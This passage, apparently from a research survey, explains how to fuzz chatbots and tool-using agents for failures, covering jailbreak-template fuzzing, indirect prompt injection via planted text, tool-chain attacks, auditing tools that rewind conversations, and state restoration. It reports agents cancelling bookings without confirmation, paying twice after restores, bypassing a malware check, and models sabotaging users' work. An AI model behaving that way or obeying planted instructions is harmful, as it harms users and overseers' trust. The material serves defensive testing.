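The fuzzer labels a turn by adding the fixed question to a copy of the conversation, then deletes the copy so that the question never affects the real conversation. After the mutated message, it continues the conversation for a few more turns, as AFLNet does with its suffix, because a concession may have no visible effect until the customer asks for something. When the fuzzer adds a conversation to the queue, it marks the turn that reached the new cell, and later mutants branch from that turn.

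Ordinary customer chats make good seed conversations. The fuzzer has to label their states before the first round, or it will count common states as discoveries.

### Mutating turns instead of bytes

AFL changes bits and bytes. This suits file formats, where one changed byte can send the program down a new branch, but in a chat message it usually just makes a typo. "Can I return my jacket?" becomes "Can I retorn my jacket?", and the chatbot answers as before. To get a different answer, the customer might have to add "it arrived ten days late", which is 24 characters long. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 2 × 10³⁴ strings of that length, and the fuzzer can't detect progress in a half-finished phrase, so it has no reason to save one.

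A conversation fuzzer can instead treat a whole user message as the smallest unit. Most of these operators have a counterpart in AFLNet:

| Operator | What it does | Example with the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Swaps the next message for one from another conversation | A question about gift cards takes the place of a complaint |
| Insert | Adds a message before the next one | The customer first asks about opening hours |
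| Delete | Leaves out a message | The customer never gives an order number |
| Duplicate | Sends a message twice | The customer repeats a question the chatbot has answered |
| Splice | Continues with the remaining messages of another conversation | Two conversations join after the delivery date comes up |
| Rewrite | Has a language model write a new version | The same complaint at half the length |

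The first five operators only rearrange messages the fuzzer already has, so they need almost no compute. Deleting turns also keeps the seeds short. But these operators can't produce new sentences, so the fuzzer also needs to rewrite messages.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, rejected AFL's byte-level changes because these tend to turn language into nonsense. Instead, they had ChatGPT mutate the seeds by writing something new in the same style, combining two texts, adding material, shortening or rephrasing. They sampled its output, so one seed could produce many different mutants. ChatGPT often failed to insert new material into a text, so they had it write an opening and put that at the front. A conversation fuzzer should likewise check that each rewrite made the intended change.

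### Messages that no longer fit

Suppose the chatbot lists three jackets and the customer writes "the second one". If the fuzzer splices that message into a conversation without a list, it makes no sense. Mutating a message can cause the same problem. If a mutated message at turn 8 leads the chatbot to ask for an order number, the recorded message for turn 9 may thank it for a refund it hasn't offered.

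Tools can make the order of turns matter even more. *Turnslide* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, gives the example of a system that may need to authenticate a user before updating an account balance. The method has language models write a state machine of the system in advance and draws sequences of tool calls from it, so the sequences are valid by design. A conversation fuzzer has only the state machine it has inferred, but it can use that machine similarly, by splicing two conversations only where they share a state identifier. This won't prevent every mismatch, because a good identifier ignores anything that doesn't affect refunds, which may include the list of jackets.

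Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, tested customer-service agents for an airline, a shop, a bank and a telecom company by sending fixed user messages in a set order, whatever the agent replied. Between 74% and 88% of the tests were valid, depending on the company. A valid test had to lead the conversation to the situation it was checking and make correct assumptions about the database and the agent's policy, so the figures don't show how many tests were invalid because a message no longer fitted the conversation. Their example test has only two messages, and fixed messages will probably stop fitting more often in longer conversations.

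The alternative is to have a language model play the customer and write each message after reading the latest reply. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) did this and used another model to check each message before sending it, which led to 16% of the messages being revised. Human raters judged 95.9% of the simulated customers' messages acceptable as responses to the conversation so far. But writing and checking each message adds at least two model calls to every turn, and a simulated customer may steer the conversation back to where it was heading before the mutation.

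A reasonable compromise is to keep a recorded message if the checking model finds that it fits, and otherwise have that model rewrite it with as few changes as possible. The fuzzer should still send a few messages that don't fit, since real customers sometimes ignore what the chatbot has just written.

### Restoring a conversation

To branch from the middle of a conversation, the fuzzer can either resend the seed's user messages or restore the full transcript, including the model's replies. Both methods give the same result for a server that always gives the same replies, but the results can be very different for a chatbot that samples its replies. Suppose a seed contains three concessions, and the chatbot makes each one in 40% of runs. Resending the user messages produces all three only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so about one mutant in 16 will start from the intended state. If the fuzzer restores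 the transcript, every mutant will start from that state.

Petri, an open-source tool for testing language models, restores transcripts this way. *inspect_petri.target*, Meridian Labs' documentation for this part of the tool, describes how a new branch replays the recorded steps up to the branch point and only then calls the model. If the new run's calls come in a different order from the recording's, the software raises an error. A fuzzer needs a similar check, or it may attribute a result to a state it never reached.

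Petri can also store finished replies for reuse, and it keeps separate entries for branches that start from the same point. Without this separation, a fuzzer that sent the same prompt 20 times could get the same stored reply 20 times, which would make it look as if the chatbot always gives that reply.

Restoring transcripts can make a rare failure look common. If the chatbot grants the refund in 10% of runs after the three concessions, the same user messages sent from the start will get all three concessions and the refund only 0.64% of the time. The tester should report both figures. A customer who adapts to each reply might succeed more often, so 0.64% isn't an upper limit on how often the failure could happen in practice.

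Restoring also affects the cost. Suppose each turn takes 600 tokens, including the reply, and the fuzzer makes 20 mutants of turn 8. The prefix is the seven turns before it:

- without reuse: 20 × 7 × 600 = 84,000 prefix tokens
- with one stored KV cache: 7 × 600 = 4,200 prefix tokens

The 20 new turns add 12,000 tokens in both cases, so the total falls from 96,000 to 16,200. The saving in time is usually smaller, because a model processes prompt tokens in parallel but writes its reply one token at a time.

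Labelling can cancel out the saving in tokens. If the fuzzer labels each mutant with a fresh pass over all eight turns, it processes another 20 × 8 × 600 = 96,000 tokens. Reading the activation from a run that starts from the stored cache uses fewer tokens, but the tester then has to calibrate the identifier on runs that use the cache in the same way.

Storing a cache for every seed isn't practical. For the modest model described earlier, the cache for 4,200 tokens takes up about 550 megabytes at two bytes per number, so 1,000 seeds would need about 550 gigabytes. The transcript of each seed takes up only about 17 kilobytes. The fuzzer can instead store just the transcript, build the cache at the start of a batch of mutants and delete it afterwards.

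A cache can be reused only up to the first change in the text. After a mutation at turn 3, the model must recompute everything from there on, and if the system prompt contains the current time, almost none of the cache may be reusable. Serving software may also share prefixes only in complete blocks of tokens, as NVIDIA's *Agent Trace Replay* describes, so the model may recompute a few tokens at the end of the shared prefix.

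### Choosing a state

The fuzzer has to divide its budget between states that have produced new seeds and states it has hardly tried. Yu and colleagues' formula for choosing seeds, which is similar to AFLNetLegion's, also works for states:

score(s) = r̄ₛ + c √(2 ln N / (nₛ + 1))

N is the number of batches so far, and nₛ is the number that started from state s. r̄ₛ is the average reward of those batches, where a batch's reward is the share of its mutants that entered the main queue or became new findings. The constant c sets how strongly the fuzzer favours states it has rarely chosen.

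The table tracks an invented campaign after 20 batches, with c = 0.2. The second and third columns give the counts and averages before round 21.

| State | Batches | Average reward | Score, round 21 | Score, round 22 | Score, round 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the conversation | 8 | 0.05 | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.216 |
| Chatbot has refused a refund | 5 | 0.02 | 0.220 | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| Chatbot accepts that the parcel was late | 4 | 0.15 | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.372 |
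| Chatbot counts from the delivery date | 2 | 0.20 | 0.483 | 0.397 | 0.399 |
| Chatbot calls an exception fair | 1 | 0.10 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.487 |

In round 21, the fuzzer chooses the delivery-date state. Only one of the 20 mutants enters the queue, so the state's average reward falls from 0.20 to 0.15. In round 22, it chooses the exception state, mainly because it has tried that state only once. Six mutants enter the queue, and the average rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The fuzzer chooses the exception state again in round 23, but no mutant enters the queue. The average falls to 0.13 and the score to 0.384, so the delivery-date state ranks first in round 24 with a score of 0.400.

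A newly discovered state has no batches yet, so in round 21 it would have scored 0.490 and been chosen first. The constant c has to suit the size of the rewards. With c = 1, the second term would be far larger than any of these averages, and the fuzzer would mostly choose whichever state it had tried least. Rewards also fall during a campaign as the cells around a state fill up, so averaging only the last few batches makes sense.

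Yu and colleagues found that this formula can get stuck on the descendants of one early success. Their alternative arranges the seeds in a tree and moves down from the root, choosing each branch by score, with some chance of stopping early and picking an older seed. It also reduces the reward for a success as the path from the root gets longer. A conversation fuzzer could use the same penalty to favour short conversations, which take less compute to continue. But Liu and colleagues found little difference between AFLNet's selection rules in their study of network fuzzing, so a tester should also run a campaign that chooses states at random.

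The fuzzer also has to choose a mutation operator. Lin and colleagues faced a larger version of this problem, with up to 11,466 combinations of a policy statement and an instruction for changing a test, and a budget of 400 attempts. They scored each instruction by

f(k) = q(θₖ) × q(μₖ) × 0.5^mₖ

θₖ is the chance that instruction k applies, μₖ is the average result of the tests it produces, and q takes an optimistic estimate of each. mₖ is the number of earlier attempts with that instruction, so each attempt halves its score. That spreads the attempts over their 91 instructions, but with only six operators it would push the fuzzer towards using them in turn.

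Lin and colleagues also rewarded instructions whose tests the agent *passed*, because a pass suggested that the test was valid. They acknowledge that this counts against instructions that expose faults. A fuzzer should reward new cells and confirmed failures instead.

### What existing model fuzzers use as feedback

GPTFUZZER applied AFL's loop to *jailbreak templates*, texts written to get around a model's refusals. It started with a pool of 77 human-written templates, mutated one, inserted a harmful question and sent the result to the model. If a classifier judged the reply harmful, GPTFUZZER added the mutant to the pool, and otherwise discarded it. Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2, even when the starting templates had failed.

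GPTFUZZER's only feedback is the classifier's verdict, which is also the oracle, so near misses earn no reward. In the tests on one question at a time, the search stopped at the first success, so until then every template had a reward of zero and the selection formula could do little more than spread the attempts evenly. GPTFUZZER doesn't track state either. Yu and colleagues converted multi-turn templates into single prompts so that each attempt needed only one query.

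More recent work uses feedback that measures partial progress. In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) wanted to use fewer queries on models whose activations they couldn't see, so they trained a probe on a second, open model to estimate how likely a prompt was to be refused. They used this score to decide which prompts to develop further. Their fuzzer reached a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than earlier methods. Xu and colleagues read neurons in the target itself before it replies, so they can rank prompts that would all be refused. Both methods work on single prompts and don't track the state of a conversation.

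Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that a second model can sometimes substitute for the target. Refusal scores from the middle layers of different models ranked prompts in much the same order, with correlations often close to 0.90. But models tend to refuse the same openly harmful requests, so this agreement doesn't show that a second model could track the state of a conversation.

RoleFUZZER tests whole conversations. Ghate and colleagues gave models roles such as tutor, financial adviser or job interviewer, each with four principles to follow. The fuzzer's coverage map has 64 cells, one for each combination of the four principles, four kinds of request and four ways of pursuing a request. A planning model writes scenarios for cells with few conversations, a simulated user acts them out over eight turns, and a judge rates every reply against every principle. In the first round, 15%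 of the conversations come from a fixed seed set, 40% are written for cells with few conversations, and 45% are variations on earlier failures. By the last round, variations make up 60%.

Each campaign had 240 conversations and covered at least 89% of the grid. Without using the grid to guide the search, the same number of conversations covered 39% to 69% of it. That comparison is slightly circular, because only one version was trying to fill the grid. The version with the grid also found 26% more types of failure on a separate measure based on text embeddings, which is better evidence. Choosing cells at random also covered most of the grid eventually, but in the campaigns where it passed 90% coverage, it needed 193 conversations on average, compared with 116 for the full method.

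Many of the failures were easy to find. For example, one model playing the tutor clearly broke the rule on academic integrity in 83.6% of conversations. The results therefore provide little evidence about failures that need a rare sequence of turns. RoleFUZZER's cells record what the user did and which principle was under pressure, but not the model's state. A conversation where a customer complains before a concession could fall into the same cell as one where the customer complains after it. RoleFUZZER's mutants are also new conversations rather than branches of old ones.

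AgentEval, an earlier tool that Lin and colleagues compare with theirs, comes closer to tracking state. It holds exploratory conversations and builds a graph in which each node is a kind of activity, such as processing an exchange, and each edge is a group of user messages that lead from one activity to another. It then writes tests for the nodes and edges. In AgentEval's own ablation, targeting nodes and edges produced tests of more distinct policy conditions than giving a model only the conversations. Lin and colleagues found that one node or edge can contain several conditions, which is a false merge. They also found that the graph is fixed before testing, so the results can't guide later tests.

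### Auditing tools that rewind

Some tools use a language model to choose each step of a search over conversations. The best known is Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, took over Petri's development in May 2026.

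Petri uses three models: an auditor that plays the user and invents the results of any tool calls, a target that responds, and a judge that scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 starting scenarios, with up to 30 turns each by default, and 38 qualities for the judge to score. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the auditor can also *roll back* the conversation, which returns the target to an earlier point while the auditor remembers the abandoned branch. For example, if the target advises a user against a reckless plan, the auditor can go back and describe the plan more mildly.

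Rolling back restores a prefix of the conversation, and the auditor's next message is the mutation. The auditor chooses both the prefix and the message by reading the text, without state identifiers or a coverage map. It typically uses the most tokens, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, because it sees the full history and reasons about its next move at every turn. The judge also needs enough context to read every branch.

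An audit doesn't always need to rewind the conversation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removed Petri's rollback tools, mainly to avoid having to choose which branch to score. A fuzzer can avoid that choice by scoring each branch as a separate conversation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has an auditor pick up an existing agent session and continue as the same user, with instructions not to push the agent towards bad behaviour. A fuzzer could likewise use existing sessions as prefixes.

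*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) provides the best evidence on how to guide such a search. It replaces Petri's rollback with *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of conversations going at once. Each turn, an auditor model writes two possible next messages for each of four conversations, the target replies to all eight, and the search keeps the best four conversations. Over 12 turns, the target writes 96 replies.

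To decide which conversations are best, they trained a linear probe on the target's activations, averaged over each turn's message and reply. The probe predicts

V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (average V of the conversations that continue from s)

where r(s) is a judge's score for the unwanted behaviour at that turn. If a conversation has scores of 0, 0 and 0.8 over three turns, the values are 0.648, 0.72 and 0.8. The first turn gets credit for leading towards the failure even though nothing has gone wrong yet, much as AFL saves a string that passes the first condition of the "bad!" program.

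They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on 18 behaviours and recorded each search's highest score on a scale from 0 to 1. Beam search that kept four conversations at random used no more tokens than Petri and scored 0.24 higher on the smallest model and 0.15 higher on the other two. Using the probe to choose which conversations to keep added another 0.06 to 0.10. Claude Opus 4.8, which chose by reading the text and forecasting the target's behaviour, worked about as well as the probe but took 288 extra model calls per audit.

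A large part of the improvement therefore came from branching at every turn instead of letting the auditor decide when to branch. This is encouraging for a fuzzer, which also branches systematically. The probe's contribution is smaller but consistent, and it is rare direct evidence that activations can guide a search through conversations. But Claude did about as well from the text alone, so the result doesn't show that activations contain anything useful that the text lacks.

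The probes also transferred between models. Jao and Lampinen took conversations with the smallest model, ran them through the larger models, and trained probes on the resulting activations. On the two larger Gemma 3 models, these probes worked as well as probes trained on those models' own conversations. On Gemma 4 31B, they beat random choice by 0.11. A tester could therefore train a probe on failures of an older or weaker model when the current one rarely fails.

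A value probe scores conversations but doesn't identify their states. Jao and Lampinen trained a separate probe for each behaviour on conversations that a judge had already scored for that behaviour, so a search that uses a probe will favour known kinds of failure. Beam search also permanently drops any conversation outside the best four, and the highest score doesn't measure how many different failures a search found. But a fuzzer could use the probe's estimate instead of the chance of "yes" when it divides each state into cells. It would then keep promising conversations from many states instead of only the four with the highest values.

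Nobody appears to have compared a search guided by an auditor's judgement with one guided by state coverage, using the same resources for each. An auditor can follow up a strange reply immediately, without calibration, but it may overlook a turn that looks harmless and matters later. A search guided by coverage could keep that turn, and its coverage map could show when hundreds of conversations have ended in the same two states. It would also keep many conversations that are new but lead to nothing useful.

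Both kinds of guidance still require a way to recognise a failure once the search produces one. In a 2026 experiment by Anthropic, an automated auditing agent working alone identified only one of three models that would sabotage their users' work. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

Jao and Lampinen's set-up would make it relatively easy to compare the two kinds of guidance fairly. A tester could keep the auditor, target and number of replies the same, but have the search prefer conversations in new states instead of those with a high predicted score.

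## Extending the method to agents that use tools

In a plain chat, the transcript and the model's weights determine how the conversation can continue. Once the model can call tools, the continuation also depends on the systems those tools access. Suppose a travel company's agent can look up, change and cancel flights. Two customers send it the same messages and get the same replies, so the activations match too. But the company's database marks one customer's ticket as non-changeable, and the agent hasn't opened that record yet. When the agent tries to change each flight, the booking tool accepts one change and rejects the other. The sessions were already in different states before those calls, but no hash of the activations could have detected this, because nothing the model had processed depended on the record.

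### Where an agent's state is

An agent may have memory that persists between sessions, in addition to the environment that its tools act on (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, *A Survey on Agentic Security*, 2025). *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists what can persist: saved preferences, task lists, permissions, login credentials, conditions that trigger a later action, and commitments to people outside the system. It also describes how text that an attacker gets into an agent's memory can take effect long after the attacker's session ends. A seed for an agent with saved memory may therefore have to cover several sessions.

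Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, write an agent's internal state as a list:

S = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Each sᵢ is the state of one component, such as the conversation, a subagent or the project folder, and the components change independently. Mailboxes, payment systems and other remote services belong to an outside world, W, and restoring the agent does not undo changes there. StateAFL could hash the memory of a single server, but a fuzzer for agents has to label the states of several components, some of which it may not control.

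### A composite identifier

One option is to combine three labels:

state = (activation label, environment hash, recent tool calls)

The activation label is the one developed for plain conversations. The recent tool calls can be the names of the last two tools the agent used. The environment hash takes more work:

1. Choose the tables and files that can affect later behaviour. Include permissions, saved memory, sent messages and pending jobs.
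2. Normalise them. Sort the rows, remove timestamps, and replace random reference numbers with "booking 1", "booking 2" and so on.
3. Hash each table with an ordinary exact hash.

StateAFL needed a locality-sensitive hash because raw memory contains unlabelled variation. A database has named fields, so the tester can remove the noisy ones first and treat any remaining difference as real. This catches small but important changes that a locality-sensitive hash could miss, such as "unpaid" becoming "paid", which alters only two characters. To find the noisy fields, the tester can replay the same tool calls on three fresh copies of the environment and see which fields vary. Some of those may still matter, such as a randomly assigned seat, so a person should check the list.

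The table shows one session with the travel agent over six steps and, at each step, compares the session with a copy that differs in one respect.

| Step | Difference in the copy | Activation label | Environment hash | Recent tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer asks to move a flight to Friday | The ticket is non-changeable, but the agent hasn't read that record | Same | Different | Same |
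| 2. The agent checks the customer's identity and opens the booking | The agent skips the check | Possibly the same | Same | Different |
| 3. The customer asks the agent to waive the change fee | The agent agrees instead of declining | Different, if the identifier works | Same | Same |
| 4. The agent reserves a seat for Friday | The tool reports success but reserves a seat for Saturday | Same | Different | Same |
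| 5. The agent schedules the card payment for midnight | After a slow response, the agent schedules it twice | Possibly the same | Different | Different |
| 6. The agent emails the new itinerary | The booking has another reference number | Same, if the threshold is right | Same, after normalisation | Same |

Only the activation label can detect the promise in step 3, because the agent hasn't acted on it yet. The wrong seat in step 4 shows up only in the environment hash, because the transcript looks correct. The tool calls are the most reliable sign of the identity check in step 2, because the check changes nothing in the database and may not change the agent's next sentence.

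The composite merges two states only if all three parts merge them, which reduces false merges but increases false splits. If each part wrongly splits 10% of matching pairs and the errors are independent, the composite wrongly splits 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of them.

The number of possible labels also multiplies. Suppose each composite label combines one of 40 activation labels, five yes-or-no facts about the environment, and the last two tool calls, with seven tools available. That gives 40 × 2⁵ × 7² = 62,720 composite labels. A campaign of 2,000 sessions with six steps each visits at most 12,000 of them. Many combinations can't occur, but the fuzzer could still find new labels in almost every session and keep nearly all the sessions.

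Tracking the three parts separately takes only 40 + 32 + 49 = 121 entries, but the fuzzer then misses new combinations of them. A reasonable compromise is to track pairs of activation label and environment hash (1,280 entries) and keep the tool calls separate (49). The pairs are worth the extra entries because some serious failures come from a mismatch between the conversation and the environment, such as an agent that proceeds as if the customer had paid when the database shows no payment. The fuzzer can store the full composite with each seed for checking, without using it to decide what is new. Nobody appears to have tested such a composite in a fuzzer.

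### VeriGrey: tool calls as feedback

Researchers have tested the tool-call part on its own. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, March 2026) presents a greybox fuzzer for agents, built by a team that includes some of the creators of AFLNet and AFLFast. The fuzzer looks for *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out.

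A small wrapper around each tool records the tool's name and arguments, then passes the call on unchanged. After each run, VeriGrey compares the whole sequence of calls with those it has already seen. If the sequence is new, it keeps the planted text as a seed. The seed gets one unit of energy for each of the following:

- a tool that no earlier run used
- a new transition from one tool to another
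- a new sequence

A seed that leads the agent to call a new tool gets three mutants, because a new tool nearly always brings a new transition and a new sequence. A seed that produces a new transition between known tools gets two, and one that produces only a new sequence of known transitions gets one. AFL may make thousands of mutants from a seed, but these counts are low because running an agent takes far longer than running a file parser.

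Including the arguments helps a fuzzer distinguish between calls to the same tool. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, runs every shell command through one tool, so the tool's name doesn't show which command ran. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent twice tried to follow the planted instructions and failed, using a different command each time, before a later attempt succeeded. Tool names alone would not have distinguished those commands. But if an agent writes free text in its arguments, such as the body of an email, almost every sequence will be new. A fuzzer should therefore normalise arguments, just as it normalises the environment.

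The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools for office work, messaging, travel and banking. It has 97 user tasks and a set of harmful tasks for an attacker to plant, each with a handwritten check for whether the agent completed it. Zhang and colleagues ran one campaign per user task for each combination of method and model, with at most 100 agent runs per campaign. Each campaign had an average of 8.7 planted tasks for the agent to complete, which leaves about 11 runs per planted task. They compared the method with a blackbox fuzzer that they wrote themselves, modelled on an earlier tool whose code wasn't available.

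| Model behind the agent | Planted tasks completed, blackbox | Planted tasks completed, VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents would do. The ablation is more useful, because it compares versions of the fuzzer on the same model, GPT-4.1:

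| Version | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7% | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% |
| Without tool-call feedback | 59.6% | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Without its prompt-mutation method | 44.0% | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% |

Removing the feedback lowered performance by 11.1 points. Removing the mutation method, which uses a language model to fit the planted text to the user's task, lowered it by 25.8 points according to the paper, although the two percentages in its table differ by 26.7. The mutation method therefore mattered more than the feedback, and someone building a conversation fuzzer should probably work on the mutations before refining the state labels.

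On hard tasks, however, feedback raised the success rate by 21.7 points, half of the full version's rate. AgentDojo rates a task as hard if it takes many steps or a sensitive action, so this fits the idea that feedback helps most when causing a failure takes several successful steps in sequence. The version without feedback both kept every mutant and gave each the same energy, so the ablation can't separate the effect of the rule for keeping seeds from that of the rule for assigning energy.

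VeriGrey starts every run from the same user request and changes only the planted text, so it never returns to the middle of a session. Each run also covers only one session, so VeriGrey wouldn't find planted text that takes effect in a later session through saved memory.

*ChainFuzzer* (2026) gives another reason to track sequences. It looks for chains of tools that carry text from an attacker to a dangerous operation, then searches for prompts that make the agent call those tools. It found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agents, and about 83% of them needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed those.

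### States from the conversation alone

A tester outside the company usually can't see tool calls, let alone activations. AgentEval, which builds a graph of an agent's activities, needs neither. It can only reset the agent, send a message and read the reply. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), it built each graph from 12 exploratory conversations of up to six turns, or 16 of up to ten turns for a banking agent with more services. A language model labels the replies, giving differently worded requests for a booking number the same label. An airline agent's graph had 46 activities and 54 transitions. To test an activity, a simulated customer follows a known route to that point and then does something unexpected, such as asking for booking details before choosing a booking.

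The tests target *boundaries*, the points where the agent has to check something before continuing. With at most 50 tests per agent, AgentEval covered 38.8 to 46.0 different boundaries on average across four agents, compared with 28.0 to 36.2 for tests that started from randomly chosen turns. Giving a language model the exploratory conversations without the graph worked almost as well for the telecom agent (38.2 against 38.8), but much less well for the airline agent (36.4 against 46.0).

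AgentEval is the strongest case for identifying states from outputs. It needs no model weights or calibration, its labels are readable, and a round of boundary testing took less than two hours. It also found serious faults. For example, the airline agent cancelled a booking worth $8,872 without asking the customer to confirm.

Covering more boundaries didn't lead to many more faults, though. Lin and colleagues checked the reported failures by hand. Their averages for the four agents add up to 8.6 confirmed faults per repetition for AgentEval, 7.8 for the random turns and 6.4 for the conversations without the graph. With so few faults, the difference between 8.6 and 7.8 could easily be chance.

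An activity label also has the same weakness as AFLNet's status codes, because it describes only the latest reply. If the travel agent checks the customer's identity before asking for confirmation in one session but skips the check in another, both sessions arrive at the same node.

Tests that check only the conversation can miss faults in an agent's tools. When Lin and colleagues changed a rule in an agent's policy, AgentEval's tests detected the change in 28 of 32 cases on average. When they made a tool return or write wrong data, the tests detected only 17 of 29, even though the researchers had chosen faults that should be visible in the conversation. If a tool silently changed the amount of a refund and the agent reported the original amount, no test that checks only the conversation could detect it. The wrong seat in step 4 is the same problem, so even a fuzzer with good conversation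 labels needs the environment hash.

### Coverage of the tools' own code

Tools are ordinary programs, so AFL's kind of coverage works for them. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) fuzzed tools from 273 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. It calls each tool directly, without an agent, using arguments in the right format, and keeps the arguments that reach new edges in the tool's code. Because many of the bugs don't cause a crash, it also derives security rules from the tool's description. For example, if a file tool is supposed to stay inside one folder, reading a file outside that folder counts as a failure.

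ToFu found 253 confirmed bugs in 118 of the servers. Without a language model in the loop, it could make more than 40 calls per second. In longer runs on 34 servers, 73% of the tools reached at least 90% of their final coverage within the first minute. Ananto and colleagues tested versions without various components, but none without coverage guidance, so it isn't clear how much that guidance helped.

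ToFu tests one call at a time and leaves sequences of calls to later work. Some bugs appear only in a sequence. For example, one call may have to create a booking before another can cancel it. Other analysis tools flagged some servers that ToFu didn't. About 63% of those servers failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran, sometimes because ToFu lacked a valid login or identifier.

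An agent fuzzer could help with both problems, since its sessions contain realistic sequences of calls with identifiers that exist. It could record the edges that each session reaches in the tools' code and keep any session that reaches a new one. A tool has a limited number of edges, so this signal shouldn't add too many sessions to the queue for long. The signal will be weak for tools that only pass requests to a browser or a remote service, because most of the relevant code is elsewhere.

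### Restoring the environment

To branch from step 4 of the booking session, the fuzzer has to restore the transcript, the files, the database, and the KV cache if it uses one. Most agent software saves only some of this. According to Wu and colleagues, LangGraph and CrewAI save the conversation and task progress, while Hermes and Cline mainly save project files. E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud machines called sandboxes, saves the files and the memory of running programs.

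Restoring only part of a session can create a state that no real session would reach. Wu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans it and records that it is clean. If the software then restores the old files but keeps the record, the agent may release the malware as verified. A fuzzer that did this by accident would report a failure it had caused. After every restore, the fuzzer should recompute the environment hash, compare it with the one stored with the seed, and stop if they differ.

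Files and running programs have to go back together. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, explain that a program left running after its files have changed back still remembers their later contents. Their comparison also shows how much the cost of saving and restoring varies:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker commit and restart | 50 ms to 10 s | 1 to 10 s | Files |
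| Copying files and replaying every action | – | 14.2 s | Files (replay rebuilds the rest) |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | Files and running programs |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Files and running programs |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms | Files and running programs |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only changes. On average, a step in DeltaBox's software-repair tests changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the program's memory. DeltaBox saves the files by making the current layer read-only and putting an empty one on top for later changes. It restores them by switching back to the old set of layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program and starts new copies from that.

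For a batch of 20 mutants, the fuzzer saves the environment once and restores it 20 times. That takes about 10 seconds with E2B, 0.05 seconds with DeltaBox, and nearly five minutes with replay. Each mutant also needs several model calls, which usually take seconds each, so E2B is probably fast enough. Ordinary fuzzers already restore snapshots between tests. For example, the one in *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) reloads a virtual machine snapshot after every test that doesn't crash the system.

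A large shared database is harder to restore. Some database systems can create a *branch*, a separate version that shares unchanged data with the original. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, one such system, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) found that Neon was 25 times slower than its competitor Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them, but Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that none of five systems completed a benchmark of this kind of branching exploration, even with a modest amount of data.

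A fuzzer can mostly avoid this problem. Exposing a fault in the travel agent doesn't take millions of bookings, so the tester can put a small database inside the sandbox, where the ordinary snapshot includes it.

### Actions that a snapshot can't undo

Restoring the sandbox doesn't undo a real email or card charge that the agent has already sent or made. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that used reference numbers to reject duplicates. When the software restored the agent to a point before the transfer, the model wrote a new reference number and the bank accepted a second payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. A fuzzer that runs 20 mutants from the step before a payment could make 20 payments.

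One solution is to record how to reverse each action. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) routes an agent's requests to remote services through a program that records this. Before a database change, the program saves the old values of the affected rows, and afterwards it notes which rows are new. To go back, it undoes the changes in reverse order and then restores the local files and programs. In the paper's tests on system and database administration, this added 1% to 3% to the time a task took.

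Planarian rejects any request it can't reverse, so an agent that normally sends emails may behave differently under test. If a remote service offers no branches of its own, only one copy of the session can use it, so the fuzzer has to test the mutants one after another. The prototype supports only database operations.

For most campaigns, simulated services like AgentDojo's are the better choice. A simulated mail server can store messages in a table inside the sandbox, so the snapshot restores them and the environment hash includes them. Simulated services should sometimes respond slowly or return an error, because faults like the double payment in step 5 may never appear if every call succeeds immediately. The tester can then retest the most important findings on the real services, using test accounts.

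The sandbox also has to protect the machine that runs the fuzzer. During Ananto and colleagues' tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another followed a path out of its folder, a third closed terminal sessions it didn't own, and a fourth started programs without limit.

Incomplete restores are also worth testing on purpose, because deployed agents return to saved points after a crash or at a user's request. Wu and colleagues used the built-in restore functions of three real systems to get agents to bypass a malware check, forward mail without permission and pay twice. A fuzzer could add incomplete restores to its mutation operators. Any failure found this way is genuine as long as the fuzzer restores exactly what the deployed software would.

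## Judging failures and testing whether activation states help

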